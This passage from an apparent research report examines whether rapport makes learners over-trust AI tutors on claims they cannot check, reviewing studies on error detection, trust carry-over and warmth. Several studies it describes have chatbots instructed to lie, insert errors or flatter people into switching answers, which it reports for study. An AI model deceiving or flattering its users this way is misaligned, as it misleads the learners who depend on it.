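Suppose, with invented numbers, that the tutor says yes to 80 percent of true claims and 20 percent of false ones. Its "yes" multiplies the odds by 4, so a claim the learner thought 50 percent likely becomes 80 percent likely. If an equally reliable cosmologist independently agrees, the odds rise to 16 to 1, or about 94 percent. If she instead asks the tutor again the next day, the odds may stay at 4 to 1.

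A chatbot can repeat the same error each time it is asked a question. In *Evaluating Engineering Students’ Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, Deutsch and Oca (2026) put basic physics questions to GPT-5.1, a since-replaced OpenAI model, 100 times each and with no memory of earlier attempts. It chose the same wrong answer every time on two of the 20 mechanics questions. Asking a different chatbot would be a better test, but two models that learned from much the same text may make the same mistake.

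An AI model's test scores are a credential of sorts, but they can be too broad to help with a particular question. Deutsch and Oca gave GPT-5.1 screenshots of physics questions, and it scored 76 percent on mechanics and 57 percent on electricity and magnetism. If a score in one part of introductory physics is such a poor guide to another, it is unlikely to be much of a guide to this year's findings in cosmology.

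Goldman's evidence on bias comes from research on cancer drugs, where 38 percent of studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. Our learner may know that her tutor's developer wants her to keep using it. But this gives her the same reason for caution about every answer, so it doesn't help her pick out the bad ones.

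The remaining evidence is the past record, which Goldman thinks may be the layperson's best. Laypeople can sometimes check a claim later that they could not check when it was made. When an astronomer's eclipse predictions keep proving correct, people who know no astronomy can infer that the astronomer has some way of knowing. The learner has a long record of this kind for the tutor's school physics and almost none for its answers about current research. Whether she is justified in using the physics record to judge the answers about research is a further problem.

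She can avoid part of this problem by asking who disagrees about dark energy, and why, rather than who is right. Goldman distinguishes the primary questions in a field, such as whether dark energy is weakening, from secondary questions about what the evidence is and how leading researchers assess it. A tutor with web search can answer secondary questions very well without knowing the answer to the primary one, and she can check its answers by opening the articles it found.

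### How often learners catch mistakes

All this assumes that a learner checks what she can. Experiments suggest that she probably won't, or won't do it well.

*Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct test. The researchers built a chatbot for introductory statistics and programmed it to make specific factual errors about the topic being studied. Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025) describes the set-up. The 177 participants, a mix of college students and adult learners, worked through practice problems on a site much like a commercial online course. They could use the chatbot, an online textbook and web search as they liked. The researchers told them to report any problems they noticed, using a button under each chatbot reply, and offered a small bonus for doing so.

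On average, participants had only about a 15 percent chance of reporting an error. Those who encountered errors got 25 to 30 percent of the practice problems right, while a group whose chatbot made no errors got 60 to 66 percent of the same problems right.

The 15 percent figure may be too low, because some people may have noticed an error without pressing the button. But practice scores probably would not have fallen so far if most participants had recognised the errors. The study was also quasi-experimental, meaning the researchers had less control over who got which treatment than in a randomised trial, so some of the gap may reflect differences between the groups. Those differences are unlikely to explain all of a gap of 30 points or more.

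The participants' accounts help explain the result. Some said they checked the chatbot only when it contradicted something they already believed. This can save an expert a lot of time, but a beginner has few beliefs for an error to contradict. Others assumed that the chatbot knew better than they did, especially when the topic was new to them. Participants who trusted the chatbot less reported its errors more often. This fits the worry that rapport leads learners to miss errors, but people who know more statistics might both trust a chatbot less and spot more errors. Participants with less chatbot experience and non-native English speakers reported fewer errors. Women and people with less prior knowledge lost more marks when the chatbot was wrong.

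Li suggests that learners first study a concept without a chatbot and start using one once they know the basics. When the topic is current research, a learner may never reach that stage. Our learner, for example, is a beginner on dark energy and will probably remain one.

Students can catch far more errors when asked to look for them. Deutsch and Oca showed 38 engineering students four of GPT-5.1's physics solutions, two right and two wrong, and asked whether each was correct. The students accepted only 7.9 percent of the wrong solutions but rejected 21.1 percent of the right ones, so they were, if anything, too suspicious. All of them had taken or were taking a relevant course, and their only task was to judge the answers. Li and colleagues' learners were trying to learn statistics and had to think of checking for themselves. The two studies differ in too many ways to show how much of the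 contrast comes from knowledge and how much from being alert to errors.

Deutsch and Oca also found that students who used AI more often judged the solutions less accurately (a correlation of −0.36). But this result is based on 38 people answering four questions each, and it is hard to reconcile with Li and colleagues' finding that people with less chatbot experience reported fewer errors. It is still unclear whether practice with AI makes people better or worse at catching its errors.

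Errors may also be easier to catch when there are more of them. In *When LLMs Hallucinate*, Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues gave 252 learners twelve maths problems. One group got no feedback, and the other three got feedback from a language model that was always right, wrong half the time or always wrong. The always-right and always-wrong groups both improved significantly, and both gained more than the group without feedback. The always-wrong group was more confused and spent longer on the problems, and Steinbach and colleagues suggest that these learners noticed the errors and thought harder as a result. The half-wrong group did not improve significantly, perhaps because its members could not tell which feedback to ignore. Learners who already knew more maths were better at recognising wrong feedback.

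Real AI tutors are wrong much less than half the time. Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch (2025), in *Can We Trust LLMs as a Tutor for Our Students?*, examined 2,389 pieces of feedback that GPT-4 had written on a statistics mock exam in January 2024. About 7 percent contained errors, some of them minor, even though the model had been given the correct solutions. Newer models should do better. But a tutor that errs one time in fourteen, or one time in a hundred, gives learners little reason to stay alert, whereas Steinbach and colleagues' learners saw errors often enough to become wary.

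A warning also doesn't necessarily send learners to another source. Nagashima, Hladký and Rief (2026), in *Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System*, ran an experiment with 252 seventh-graders in Tokyo, whose maths tutor had a cartoon fox that gave hints. They warned some pupils that the fox could make mistakes and told the rest only to read its messages carefully. The fox made no mistakes. The warned pupils asked it for more hints, 1.09 per step compared with 0.75. The researchers logged only what pupils did inside the tutor, so some may also have asked a neighbour. In a follow-up to the statistics study, Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, found that shorter replies helped learners detect errors involving faulty logic but did not lead them to use other resources more.

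When a learner misses a tutor's mistakes, the tutor looks more reliable than it is. The invented tutor is right 95 times in 100 on school physics. If a learner catches 15 percent of its mistakes, she will notice fewer than one per hundred answers. If she counts every other answer as correct, the tutor will look more than 99 percent reliable. On unsettled research, it is right only 75 times in 100, but she can't catch any of its mistakes, so it will look 100 percent reliable if she counts the same way.

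## Whether trust earned on checkable lessons carries over to uncheckable claims

Suppose a learner has seen that dozens of her AI tutor's physics answers were correct, but has never been able to check one about dark energy. We assume that she judges its answers about dark energy by its record on physics. If she does, researchers must account for the effect of that record before they can measure the effect of rapport on her trust.

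### How trust follows performance

Research on automation mostly explains people's trust in a machine by what they have seen it do. In *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021), people made predictions with advice from an AI system, and some learned the true outcome after each one. Those people trusted the system more as they watched it do well. When they relied on advice that turned out worse than their own guess, they trusted the system less the next time. This worsened their later predictions, because the system was better than they were on average.

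People also stop watching a machine that is nearly always right, which human-factors researchers call complacency. A standard review, Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), concluded that complacency arises when checking the machine competes with people's other tasks for attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not remove it. *Humans and Automation*, by Parasuraman and Riley, lists a machine's reliability and consistency among the factors that affect how well people monitor it. In hospitals, according to PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, people are less likely to question a system once they think it is right at least 70 percent of the time.

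Physics lessons seem likely to make learners complacent about checking the tutor's claims. A learner halfway through a problem about a block on a slope is thinking about the block, and she would have to stop to check the tutor's formula for friction. Complacency can make the tutor's record on physics look better than it is, because she misses errors she could have caught. It doesn't change how much she checks the dark energy answer, since she can't check that at all.

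### How much a good record can explain

Suppose she has checked 60 of the tutor's physics answers and confirmed 57. To turn this into an estimate of its accuracy, she needs a starting point. The simplest is a uniform prior, which means that before the first lesson she considers every accuracy from 0 to 100 percent equally likely. After k right answers out of n, the accuracy she should expect is then

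(k + 1) / (n + 2),

which here is 58/62, or about 0.94. The starting point hardly matters after 60 answers. If she had begun by expecting 90 percent accuracy, and had held that view as firmly as if she had already checked ten answers, she would arrive at 66/70, which is also about 0.94.

Her belief in an answer about current research depends on how far she thinks the physics record applies to it. Call the estimate from the record r. Let p be the accuracy she would expect on research questions if she had no record to go on, and let w be the weight she gives the record, from 0 to 1. Her belief is then

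b = wr + (1 − w)p.

Suppose p is 0.60, because she knows that unsettled questions are hard. With full carry-over (w = 1), she gives the tutor's research answers 94 percent credence. With half weight, she gives them 77 percent. If the tutor is right about research 75 percent of the time, full carry-over makes her over-trust it by 19 points, even without any rapport. Half weight leaves her only 2 points too high. If she ignored the record, she would be 15 points too low, so some carry-over makes her estimate more accurate.

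Complacency can make the error larger. As in the earlier example, a learner who misses most of the tutor's mistakes may think it is more than 99 percent reliable on physics. If the learner then trusts it just as much on claims they cannot check, they over-trust it by about 24 percentage points.

How much weight the tutor's record deserves depends on why it did well at physics. If it did well because its training text contained thousands of correct explanations of the pendulum, the record is weak evidence that it understands a measurement published in July. If it did well because it looks things up and reports them accurately, the same method should help with dark energy. Goldman's astronomer earned trust by predicting eclipses, and the layperson wanted to know about another eclipse, so the whole record applied. But our learner has only seen the tutor answer questions that a beginner can check,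 and a tutor is most likely to get those right.

In this model, the effect of rapport is the difference in belief between a learner who has a bond with the tutor and one who doesn't, when both have seen the same record and heard the same answer with the same stated confidence. In the example from the start of the report, the learner with the friendly tutor gave its research answers 90 percent credence, and the learner with the curt tutor gave them 85 percent. If p is 0.60 for both, the first learner gave the physics record a weight of about 0.89 and the second gave it about 0.75. Rapport could raise the weight, because a learner who feels she knows her tutor may assume that it is equally careful about everything. Rapport could also raise p, so that she would believe the tutor more readily even without a record.

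Holding the record equal is hard because rapport may change what the learner notices. A learner who is fond of her tutor may check less and so catch fewer mistakes. Comparing only what the two learners ended up believing would mix this difference in r with any difference in w or p. To isolate the rapport effect, researchers would have to show both learners the same right and wrong answers and make sure that both noticed the wrong ones. Even then, a learner who has bonded with her tutor might give an error less weight. *Charm-bots*, by Molina, Lum and colleagues, describes a proposal by Nasser Shahrasbi to test whether people tolerate more mistakes from an empathetic agent if they began the task with it.

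### Whether people carry trust over

*Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise* (Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves, 2024) reports the most direct test of whether trust carries over. The researchers asked 300 people to judge whether a simulated AI had labelled pictures correctly, and did not tell them whether their judgments were right. Half the participants saw animals, some familiar (a cat, a horse) and some obscure (a markhor, a kakapo). The other half saw shapes, some ordinary, such as circles, and some that the researchers had invented and given names like "Scleratice".

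Much like our learner, participants could check some of the AI's claims but not others. They judged labels on familiar pictures with 99.7 percent accuracy for shapes and 90 percent for animals, but did no better than chance on unfamiliar ones. They were more likely to accept the AI's label for an unfamiliar picture if it had just labelled a familiar one correctly, with odds of acceptance 1.62 times as high for shapes and 1.56 times as high for animals. Someone who would otherwise accept half of the unfamiliar labels would then accept about 61 or 62 percent of them.

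This is good evidence that people carry trust over without feedback. The experiment measured the influence of one preceding answer, so 60 answers could have a much larger influence. Carrying trust over was also fairly sensible in this experiment, because the AI got better or worse for a whole block of pictures at a time. Pareek and colleagues point out that the same shortcut leads people to trust a machine too much when its accuracy differs between familiar and unfamiliar tasks, as our invented tutor's does.

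They also found that people's trust depends on more than performance. After a block in which the AI was right only 20 percent of the time, most participants read a message from it, and its accuracy then recovered. Those who read that its underlying model had been updated ended up trusting it more than they had at the start. They rated it about 0.7 points higher on a seven-point scale than people who had read no message, although the AI performed identically for both groups. An apology restored a little over half a point more trust than a denial. Developers update tutors often, and an announcement like this might raise a learner's trust before she has checked any new answers.

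Pareek and colleagues' participants were not told that a kakapo was harder for the AI than a cat. But a question about dark energy sounds harder than one about a pendulum, and people may take this into account. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 18,972 judgements of this sort. They asked people how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them its answer to a different question, and let them revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 test sets covering subjects from law to logic puzzles.

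For most random pairs of questions, people did not revise their estimate. Vafa and colleagues trained a small language model to predict when people would revise, and the predicted chance averaged 46 percent after a wrong answer and 32 percent after a right one. In one example, a right answer to an easy question about colour was unlikely to change what people expected on a hard chemistry question, but a wrong answer was more likely to.

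These results suggest that one correct answer about a pendulum does little for a tutor's credibility on dark energy, which is evidence against full carry-over of trust. However, participants saw only one answer before revising, so the study can't show what happens after weeks of correct answers.

Vafa and colleagues also tested how well people's expectations matched what eight language models could do. When wrongly trusting a model and wrongly doubting it counted equally, people's expectations fitted GPT-4 best. When a user had to be 99 percent sure before relying on a model, GPT-4 came last, though the scores were close (0.379, compared with 0.392 for the best), because its correct answers led people to expect too much of it on other questions. Another model, Llama-2, worked out a quantity in economics correctly and then failed at basic arithmetic. Current tutors would rarely make that mistake,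 so these particular mismatches are out of date.

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) cites two experiments in which people judged an AI system less accurate when it failed at an easy task than when it failed at a hard one. A mistake about a pendulum would therefore damage a tutor's reputation more than a mistake about dark energy, even if the learner could detect both. As tutors improve at school physics, they make fewer of the mistakes that would make learners most wary.

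### Five conversations with an adviser

The AI in those studies only gave answers, whereas a tutor also explains and argues. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested how a track record affects trust in an AI that holds a conversation. Participants first answered 30 questions with two possible answers each, mostly about physics, probability and logic. One was whether the water level in a swimming pool rises or falls when someone drops a rock from a canoe into the pool (it falls). Participants got about half of the questions right.

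Participants then discussed five of the questions, one at a time, with an adviser and answered each again. The adviser was a language model instructed to argue for whichever answer the researchers assigned and allowed to lie. Over the first four conversations, it built a good record by always arguing for the right answer, a bad record by always arguing for the wrong answer, or a mixed record by doing each half the time. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. The main measure was how often participants adopted its answer to that last question.

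In Experiment 1, 123 students learned the correct answer after each conversation. They had been unsure about the last question, so about 40 percent would have switched by chance. The adviser with a good record persuaded 95 percent of students, the one with a mixed record 80 percent and the one with a bad record 61 percent. The adviser with a good record was just as persuasive when it argued for a wrong answer to the last question, persuading 96 percent, although that figure comes from only 24 participants.

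Experiment 2 repeated the procedure with 128 students, but Jones and colleagues did not tell them the correct answers. Without that feedback, the adviser's record made almost no difference. It persuaded 90 percent of participants when it had been right every time, 88 percent when its record was mixed and 89 percent when it had been wrong four times in a row.

Experiment 3 was larger, and the researchers randomly chose which of its 420 students would learn the correct answers. The adviser also had a harder task, because it always argued for the wrong answer on the last question, which was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95 percent on average). Among students who had learned the correct answers, an adviser with a good record persuaded 67 percent and one with a bad record persuaded 21 percent. Among the other students, the figures were 38 percent for a good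 record and 48 percent for a bad one, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.35).

Some students in this experiment had no conversation and saw only a one-line hint giving the adviser's answer. Students followed hints much less often than advice given in conversation (17 percent compared with 42 percent). The adviser's record mattered for hints too. With feedback, students followed 25 percent of hints from an adviser with a good record and 6 percent from one with a bad record. Without feedback, the figures were 19 and 16 percent.

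This comparison helps separate the record from rapport, because hardly anyone forms a bond with a one-line hint. If the record had worked mainly by building a relationship, it should have had a larger effect in conversation. Jones and colleagues found no significant difference in the record's effect on their main measure. On a second measure, the change in participants' confidence, the record did have a larger effect in conversation, but the difference was only just significant (p = 0.049). The simplest reading is that people learn that a source is usually right, as they would with a good thermometer. Conversation also makes the source more persuasive, whether through better arguments, friendliness or both.

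In Experiment 4, American adults recruited online got advice from either GPT-5 or another participant, and all of them learned the correct answers. Over all five questions, people ended up with the AI adviser's answer 83 percent of the time and the human adviser's 65 percent. On the last question, AI advisers with a good record persuaded 90 percent of people, and those with a mixed record persuaded 55 percent. For human advisers, the figures were 51 and 45 percent, a difference that could be due to chance.

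Human advisers may have got so little credit for being right because they explained right answers badly. When they had to argue for a true answer, they made false statements in 35 percent of conversations, compared with about 5 percent for the AI. One told a participant that Mount Everest is not even a mile tall. If so, a tutor that explains pendulums well gains more trust from being right about them than a source that gives correct answers but explains them badly.

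People also trusted the AI from the start. In Experiment 4, the AI adviser persuaded 83 percent of those who disagreed with it on the first question, before it had any record. After four right answers it persuaded 90 percent, not a significant increase. Jones and colleagues consider this comparison flawed, because the adviser had argued for true answers more often on the first question than on the last. With a better-matched comparison, its success rose from 74 to 90 percent (p = 0.041), but this increase was not significant in another version of the analysis. Trust fell when people saw the adviser fail, but exposure alone did not increase it. In Experiment 2, where nobody learned the correct answers, persuasion did not change systematically from one conversation to the next.

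Premise 2 therefore needs amending. The worked example assumed that a learner with no record of the tutor's accuracy would give its research answers 60 percent credence. If people start out trusting AI, this is probably too low. Suppose she would give them 80 percent (an illustration, since a rate of persuasion is not a credence). Giving the physics record half weight then raises her credence to 87 percent, 12 points too high. Even if she ignored the record, her credence would be 5 points too high. The good record may preserve her existing trust more than it creates new trust, and the dark energy answers can't reduce that trust because she never learns which of them are wrong.

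When Jones and colleagues pooled the four experiments, they found that AI advisers were more persuasive when arguing for true answers than for false ones, but only against people who were already confident in their own answer. They estimated the advantage at about 17 percentage points when people were 90 percent confident and about 1 point when they were 50 percent confident. A beginner asking about dark energy has little confidence in any answer, so a false one may persuade her about as easily as a true one.

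Suspicion did not always help either. After the first experiment, participants said they would be unlikely to follow the advice of the adviser with a bad record in real life (2.5 out of 7), yet it had just persuaded 61 percent of them. In the second experiment, people had some sense that the adviser with a good record was wrong less often than the others, but this did not affect how often they adopted its answer. A learner might sincerely say that she is wary of her tutor's views on cosmology and still repeat them to a friend.

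One finding does suggest that rapport helps to persuade people. Jones and colleagues used a language model to label the tactics in all 3,563 conversations, and flattery was the tactic most closely associated with persuasion. When an AI adviser flattered a participant who disagreed with it, the odds of persuasion were about 1.5 times as high. They were 2.5 times as high when the researchers counted only flattery in the adviser's opening message, which makes it less likely that the adviser was flattering people because they had already begun to agree. But the researchers did not assign flattery at random, so they can't say that it caused the persuasion.

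The experiments cannot measure the effect of rapport, because Jones and colleagues' published instructions told the adviser to try to build rapport, whatever its record. A bond also had little time to form, since the five conversations took place in one sitting and lasted 1.2 minutes on average in the first experiment. Unlike the experiments' adviser, a normal tutor is not instructed to argue for a wrong answer, and its accidental mistakes may be less persuasive than deliberate lies. Participants also earned nothing extra for being right, so they may have thought less hard than a motivated learner would.

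The most important limit for premise 2 is that the last question was the same kind as the first four. Participants carried trust from one puzzle to another, which is easier to justify than carrying it from school physics to unsettled cosmology. Pareek and colleagues' experiment comes closer to testing the second kind of transfer, but the obscure animals it used had settled names that any zoologist could have confirmed.

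### When the errors come

The effect of a mistake may also depend on when the learner discovers it. In *The Trust Recovery Journey* (Kahr, Rooks and colleagues, 2024), 208 people judged 14 legal cases before and after receiving advice from an algorithm, which made an error either early or late in the series. Their trust fell after either error but recovered quickly. Their reliance on the advice also fell and recovered after an early error, but it did not fall significantly after a late one. Kahr and colleagues think that people build up trust in a system that performs well and then tolerate an occasional error.

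Studies of robots disagree about when a mistake damages trust most. *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (Freel, Pias and colleagues, 2025) describes one experiment in which people lost more trust when a robot failed at the end of a task, and another in which they lost more when it made a severe error at the beginning. In their own experiment, Freel and colleagues had 364 people watch an AI system classify 14 images with at most one mistake. They concluded that both the timing and the severity of the mistake affected trust, and warned that a designer could win undeserved trust by making sure a session ends well.

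In a betting game described in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, a few errors with misleading confidence estimates damaged people's trust, which recovered very slowly. People may forgive a system's errors more easily when it doesn't sound sure.

After forty hours of lessons, any error our learner discovers is a late one, and she is likely to reach current research only once she knows some physics. If the pattern Kahr and colleagues found holds over months, she could read in the news that her tutor was wrong about dark energy and still rely on it almost as much as before. A mistake about friction in the first week might have made her more careful. But 14 legal cases are a short history compared with months of tutoring, and she might lose more trust in the tutor if it had stated its claim about dark energy with certainty.

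## Whether warmth and patience make people accept more

Premise 3 is that rapport makes learners believe a tutor more than its track record warrants. No long study of learners has tested this, so the best evidence comes from experiments, most of which last a few minutes. They vary a machine's warmth, meaning wording that leads people to infer friendly intent, and measure whether people trust the machine or follow its advice.

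### When warmth is evidence

It can be sensible to believe a friendly person more than a cold one. In 1995, Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman published a model of trust in organizations that researchers still use. In their model, people judge someone's trustworthiness by ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is skill in a particular area. Benevolence is wanting to help the person who trusts you, apart from any benefit to yourself. Integrity is keeping to principles that the other person accepts, such as honesty.

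Benevolence matters because a knowledgeable person can still be a bad source. A physics teacher who cares about a pupil will look up a figure instead of guessing it, and will admit when a question is too hard. An equally knowledgeable teacher who doesn't care might bluff. A pupil who notices real kindness therefore has more reason to believe the teacher. But a kind person may lie to spare someone's feelings, so integrity matters too, and kindness doesn't make up for not knowing the subject.

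Warmth is a useful sign of benevolence in people partly because it is tiring to fake for long. A language model's warmth is a style that its developer trained into it, and the model can keep it up forever. Goldman's method of updating odds shows why this matters. When a learner notices that a reply is warm, she should multiply her odds that it is correct by

P(warm | correct) / P(warm | wrong).

Suppose a human teacher gives 90 percent of correct answers warmly but only 60 percent of wrong ones, because they become curt when they don't know the material well. A correct answer is then 1.5 times as likely to be warm as a wrong one, so a warm answer should raise a learner's confidence in a claim from 75 percent to about 82 percent. If an AI tutor is warm in every reply, its warmth shouldn't change her confidence at all. If training a model to be warm also made it less accurate, learners would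 have reason to trust a warm tutor less than a plain one.

Mayer and colleagues also expected benevolence to matter more as a relationship develops, because people need time to see how someone treats them. If the same is true of AI, short experiments will underestimate the effect of rapport on a learner with forty hours of lessons.

### The Dr Fox lecture

A 1973 hoax is the classic demonstration that people can be impressed by manner alone. Donald Naftulin, John Ware and Frank Donnelly hired an actor, introduced him as Dr Myron L. Fox, an expert on applying mathematics to human behaviour, and had him lecture on game theory in the training of doctors. They coached him to fill the lecture with double talk, invented words, contradictions and jokes. Three audiences, 55 people in all, saw him live or on video. Most were educators or mental health professionals. Most of their answers on a feedback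 form were favourable, and one person reported having read Dr Fox's publications.

Naftulin and colleagues' form asked whether the speaker seemed interested in his subject, used enough examples and stimulated the audience's thinking. It didn't ask what anyone believed, so the lecture doesn't prove that a charming speaker can make an audience believe nonsense, though people often cite it as proof. The study also didn't include a version in which Dr Fox gave the lecture dully. His impressive credentials may have won people over as much as his delivery did, and an audience that knew no game theory might have blamed itself for being confused.

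Later researchers filmed lectures that varied in the speaker's expressiveness and the amount of real content. Philip Abrami, Les Leventhal and Raymond Perry reviewed these experiments in 1982 and found that expressive delivery had a substantial effect on students' ratings of the teacher but a small effect on how much they learned. Content had a substantial effect on learning and a small effect on ratings. So a learner's praise for a lively tutor is weak evidence of how much she has learned from it. Neither measure shows whether she believes the tutor, since a student can reproduce a claim in a test without accepting it.

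### Friendly greetings and perceived competence

*REL-A.I.* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) tested more directly whether people rely on an AI system's answers. Fifty people played a trivia game with two AI agents. For each question, they saw the opening of the agent's reply, such as "I'm certain it's...", but never the answer. They could rely on the agent, gaining points if it was right and losing points if it was wrong, or choose to look the answer up later and score zero.

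The answers were hidden, so players couldn't check them, and those who didn't know the answer themselves could judge a reply only by its manner. The two agents expressed the same mix of certainty and doubt, but one began half its replies with a greeting. On average across five greetings, the greeting raised that agent's perceived warmth by 33 percent, its perceived competence by 8 percent and players' reliance on it by 1.7 percent.

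Phrases that raised perceived warmth more did not always raise reliance more. "I'm happy to help!" had the largest effect on both, raising perceived warmth by 49 percent and reliance by 2.9 percent. But "Thank you for the question!" raised perceived warmth by 34 percent and reliance by only 1.1 percent, while "I can assist you with that" raised reliance by 1.7 percent even though it raised perceived warmth by only 13 percent and made the agent seem less human.

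The study's better-known figure is 30 percent. The abstract of the final version, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2025), which covers nine studies with 450 participants, says that polite openings make people see a model as more competent and "in turn" rely on it 30 percent more. In the 2024 preprint, Zhou and colleagues got that figure by grouping players by how much more competent they thought the greeting agent was than the plain one, then comparing reliance between the groups. The groups were based on players' own ratings, not random assignment, so the 30 percent difference is a correlation. Players may have rated an agent as competent because they had already decided to rely on it. In the preprint, the effect attributable to the greetings is the 1.7 percent.

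In Zhou and colleagues' study, groups of players who saw the agent as warmer also relied on it more (a correlation of 0.78), but perceived competence was more strongly correlated with reliance (0.96). When the researchers put warmth, competence and human-likeness into one analysis, competence was the dominant predictor of reliance. Matej Hrkalovic, Dudzik and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern among people who had to choose partners to work with and could get support from an AI system. Those who thought the AI intellectually capable relied on it more, but thinking it socially capable did not predict greater reliance. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025), people who credited a model with more intelligence took more of its advice, while those who credited it with more capacity for experience, such as emotions,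 took less.

If warmth makes people believe a tutor more, it probably does so by making the tutor seem more competent. Warmth in people often has the opposite effect and makes them seem less competent. Zhou and colleagues saw no such trade-off with their agents, since the greetings raised ratings of both warmth and competence.

Their two other experiments, with 50 new people each, show that a greeting has little effect compared with how confident the agent sounds. In one, players used five agents that answered questions on different subjects. On maths questions, players relied on the agent 90 percent of the time when it sounded certain, 59 percent when it sounded moderately confident and 15 percent when it sounded unsure. Subject also made a difference. Players relied on moderately confident answers about 50 percent of the time in law, compared with 59 percent in maths. Zhou and colleagues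 suggest that people still think of computers as good at calculation. Our learner may therefore trust a tutor more on cosmology, because that subject is full of numbers.

In the remaining experiment, two agents each gave 30 replies. Twenty of each agent's replies were moderately confident, such as "I'm pretty sure it's...". The other 10 were highly confident for one agent and unsure for the other. Players relied on the moderately confident replies about 5 points more often when they came from the agent that was sometimes unsure. But they rated that agent less competent (2.45 out of 5, versus 3.35), and only 40 percent were willing to work with it again, versus 74 percent for the other agent. A tutor that often admits doubt may therefore lose some learners to one that sounds sure.

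In *Understanding Human-AI Trust in Education*, Pitts and Motamedi (2025) asked 229 undergraduates how much they agreed with statements about using a chatbot for learning. Some statements measured human-like trust, using Mayer and colleagues' factors of ability, benevolence and integrity. Others measured the functionality, helpfulness and reliability that make up system-like trust, the kind people have in a spreadsheet.

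Human-like trust better predicted whether students felt they could depend on a chatbot while learning (standardized coefficient 0.54, compared with 0.38 for system-like trust). System-like trust much better predicted whether they intended to use one (0.71, compared with 0.06). This difference resembles the gap between trust and reliance that Pal and colleagues found in their interviews. The first result seems to support the worry about rapport, because students who see a chatbot as well-meaning are readier to depend on it. But human-like trust in this survey includes ability, and agreeing that a chatbot is "competent and effective" has nothing to do with warmth. Students' scores for the two kinds of trust were also so highly correlated (0.82) that Pitts and Motamedi could not show that the two were distinct.

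### Human-like chatbots in six countries

The largest experiment gives premise 3 little support. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) had 2,400 people in Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States chat with GPT-4o for about four minutes on everyday topics such as food. The study independently varied the chatbot's design (machine-like or human-like) and its conversation style (factual or sociable). The human-like design had a human name and picture, used emojis and informal language, and varied its response times. The sociable chatbot was warm and empathetic, asked friendly follow-up questions and adapted to the user's style.

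People rated the chatbot with both features as more human-like than the one with neither, by 0.39 points on a five-point scale. They also rated it higher on six other qualities, including warmth and empathy. Their ratings of competence and intelligence did not differ significantly between the two.

The researchers measured trust with a trust game. In the usual version, a player hands some points to a partner, the experimenter multiplies them, and the partner decides how many to give back. A player who expects fair treatment hands over more. In this study, participants could entrust up to 100 points to the chatbot, with real rewards at stake. Those who had talked to the most human-like version entrusted almost exactly as much as those who had talked to the least human-like one. The sample was large enough to rule out anything more than a small difference (a fifth of a standard deviation) between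 any two versions.

This null result is informative because the trust game depends on the partner's goodwill, so warmth should affect it more readily than it affects belief in a fact about galaxies. But the game does not measure acceptance, since a player can expect a chatbot to cheat at points and still believe what it says about physics. Four minutes of talk about cooking is also unlikely to create a bond.

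Some countries differed from the average. Brazilians who talked to a more human-like chatbot reported more trust in AI and were more likely to see the chatbot as a friend. Japanese participants reported less trust when the chatbot had a human-like design without the sociable conversation, so warmth can't explain that drop. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues regard these comparisons as exploratory because they had only about 100 people per version in each country. A tutor's manner might still affect learners differently in Brazil and Japan.

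In a companion study, 1,100 people in ten countries described what had made a chatbot seem human or not. Thirty-two percent mentioned the flow of the conversation, 24 percent mentioned whether it understood their point of view, and fewer than 0.5 percent mentioned warmth. Flow and understanding are closer to what Tickle-Degnen and Rosenthal call coordination, which the experiments on greetings and compliments leave out. Learners might believe a tutor that always grasps what they are stuck on more than one that merely sounds kind, and in school physics some of that belief would be justified.

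### Small talk, politeness and flattery

Warmth might also matter after a machine has made a mistake. In 2018, Gale Lucas and colleagues had a small humanoid robot try to persuade people to agree with its rankings in two tasks. The robot made conversational errors during the first task, the second task or neither. Between the tasks, some people made small talk with it and others did something unrelated.

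Lucas and colleagues found that small talk helped their robot recover from errors in the first task and gave it more influence in the second. But small talk made errors more damaging when they came after it. They think a pleasant chat extends the period in which the robot performs well, so a later error is more of a shock. A learner with a long, friendly history with a tutor might therefore judge it more harshly if she catches a mistake, although Kahr and colleagues found that people hardly changed their reliance on an algorithm after a late error. People could see the robot's errors, though, whereas a learner rarely finds out that a tutor was wrong about dark energy.

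Human-factors researchers studied machine etiquette, meaning how politely a machine behaves, well before chatbots. The most striking result for premise 3 comes from a flight simulator study that Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Miller published in 2004. People performed about as well with a polite but unreliable system as with a rude but reliable one, and reported trusting the two about equally, so good manners seemed to make up for errors. Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin, in *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, note that later attempts to reproduce the benefits of etiquette have had mixed results. More recently, Guyton and colleagues found that people using more advanced automation performed better when the system was less polite, and its tone may have made them less sure of themselves and more willing to comply.

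Pak and colleagues then ran their own experiment with 196 students, 120 of whom had help from a simulated chatbot. The quiz had 30 hard multiple-choice questions on subjects such as physics and history, and the chatbot gave a false answer to nine of them. For example, it attributed Hearst Castle, a mansion in California, to an imaginary Italian called Giancarlo Fabbroni instead of its architect, Julia Morgan. Of the 120 students with the chatbot, 68 got neutral answers and 52 got polite versions of the same answers.

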